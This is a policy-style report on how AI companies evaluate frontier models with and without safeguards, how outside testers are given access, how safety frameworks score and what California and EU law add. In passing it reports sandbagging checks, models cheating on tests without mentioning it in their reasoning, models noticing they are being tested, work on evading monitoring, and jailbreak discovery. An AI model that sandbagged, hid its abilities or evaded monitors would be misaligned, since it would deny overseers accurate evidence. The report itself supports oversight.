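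Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. That version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. To see how Opus 5.5 behaved as an agent, Anthropic tested it without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. It helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often, so the released product depends heavily on filters outside the model.

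Anthropic has made those filters stricter than it intends them to be in the long run, accepting more false alarms for a wider safety margin. It says they are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. A jailbreak tester would therefore need to know which model wrote an answer before drawing any conclusion from it about Opus 5.5.

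Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* attributes this caution to Opus 5.5's ability to exploit security flaws, which was comparable to that of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released Opus 5 with looser restrictions because it was less capable of this. So a capability result determined the safeguards here too, although Anthropic measured the capability against another model rather than a fixed score.

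Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. It cites external testing to support the company's finding that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic has also looked for sandbagging in its capability tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a February 2026 check on that model, in which another model read 1,000 test records for signs of sandbagging or refusal. He objects that a model hiding its abilities might not mention this in its visible reasoning. This is a strong objection, because the models in AISI's study often cheated without writing anything about it. Reading records is still an easy way to catch refusals and careless sandbagging, but it can't replace further training on the tasks.

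*Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy puts less weight on whether a model passes or fails a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets Anthropic consider evidence that a single score would miss, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which result would have changed a decision.

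### What has changed since 2025

Bowen and colleagues surveyed what companies had published by early 2025 and found that they rarely reported results both before and after adding safeguards:

| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | Reported | Reported |
| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | Reported, on a "low-refusal" version | Not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | Not reported | Reported |
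| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | One sentence, with no version specified | Unclear |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | Not reported | Basic tests only |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | Not reported | Not reported |

Google's choice to test Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on was particularly hard to defend, because one of its services let customers train the model further on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. OpenAI was the most open company in the survey, but not consistently. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) notes in its summary of the survey that OpenAI released its Deep Research product with a "medium" risk rating and only a promise to publish the evaluations later.

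Outside evaluators mostly tested finished models. METR and the UK institute tested models with their safeguards on, and Bowen and colleagues suspected that the companies hadn't given the two groups access to versions without safeguards.

That has changed in the two 2026 cases. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of Astra as well as versions with safeguards, and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's filters off. Anthropic now reports on its safeguards as well as on what its models can do. Anthropic's change is more informative, because OpenAI was already publishing both kinds of result in 2025. Neither case shows what Google, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek do now.

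Outside testers still get little time with models. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way, partly because the model often mentioned that it was being tested. AISI also said that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on whether Astra could evade monitoring.

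### What the companies' policies commit them to

System cards show what a company did for one model. Stelling and colleagues examined what companies have promised to do for future models by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 51%. The potential for improvement varies a good deal by subject:

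| Subject | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes and checks decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other measures | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

Companies could quickly improve their decision-making by copying one another. Their limits are harder to improve this way, because even the best practices score only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. This gap is serious because the policies are meant to link test results to actions.

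The wording also lets companies do less than a reader might expect. Many say only that they "may consider" pausing development, and don't say who would decide. Several judge their risks relative to their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in other industries check whether a company's own findings are right.

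These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI, for example, followed its policy to its own disadvantage when it delayed Astra. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. They are more critical of policies that became weaker without explanation. Anthropic has since improved on this point. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to its policy, including an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

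### What the law adds

Laws in California and the European Union now refer to these policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers how they use models internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as one. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test a helpful-only version of every model.

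Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risks can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. The code requires the company to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, whereas regulators in California largely have to accept whatever a company chooses to promise.

The Act doesn't directly call for both kinds of test, but the second draft of the Code did. Under that draft, developers would compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, and evaluate its ability separately from its propensity, including refusal. Bowen and colleagues welcomed this but warned that later drafts might differ. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required only "reasonable care", without specifying which tests a developer would need.

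Under such a comparison, a developer couldn't present a high refusal rate as proof that its model was harmless, but it could still submit a capability score that nobody had tried to disprove. As the two reviews describe them, none of these provisions assigns anyone to check the passes for cheating or to look for better elicitation after the failures. The US agencies' practices from October 2026 do call for attacks, but on the controls around an AI agent, and the practices are voluntary.

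Regulators could fill this gap without specifying a method. They could require developers to name the people who tried to overturn each important capability result, and to report how much time and access those people had and what they found. There may be too few qualified testers to do this for every model, so regulators could reasonably limit the requirement to results that would allow a company to use weaker safeguards, such as a finding that a model isn't CB-2 or isn't Critical.

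### How much to publish

Outsiders can check a capability result only if they know how the developer got it. Publishing a result also puts pressure on other developers, who then find it harder to argue that releasing that kind of result is impractical.

Developers also have strong security reasons to withhold details. OpenAI hasn't named the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because the flaws may still be unpatched. It has shown its detailed scenarios for biological attacks to selected outsiders but not to the public. Published test questions can end up in training data, which is one reason OpenAI now prefers unpublished laboratory results for its biology tests.

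The best evidence for keeping the details of safeguards secret comes from OpenAI's jailbreak tests. Its testers could read the model's reasoning and the company's internal rules, and OpenAI says this made jailbreaks easier to find. The same information would presumably help attackers too.

Bowen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which every company would say publicly whether a model had crossed its limits, and would give full methods and results to a government body if publishing them was unsafe. This keeps unsafe details private, but the public has to trust the government body, which may not have the staff or time to redo the work. Private review is also a poor substitute for publication when the developer picks the reviewers and decides what they see.

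Developers can publish much of what readers need without helping an attacker, including which version they tested, how often it refused, how many attempts and tokens it had, whether anyone trained it on the tasks, and how much time outsiders had to look for mistakes. For example, readers can use OpenAI's two sets of biology scores to work out how many questions Astra refused and whether those refusals changed the result. Readers had no way to check Meta's single sentence about Llama 3.1.
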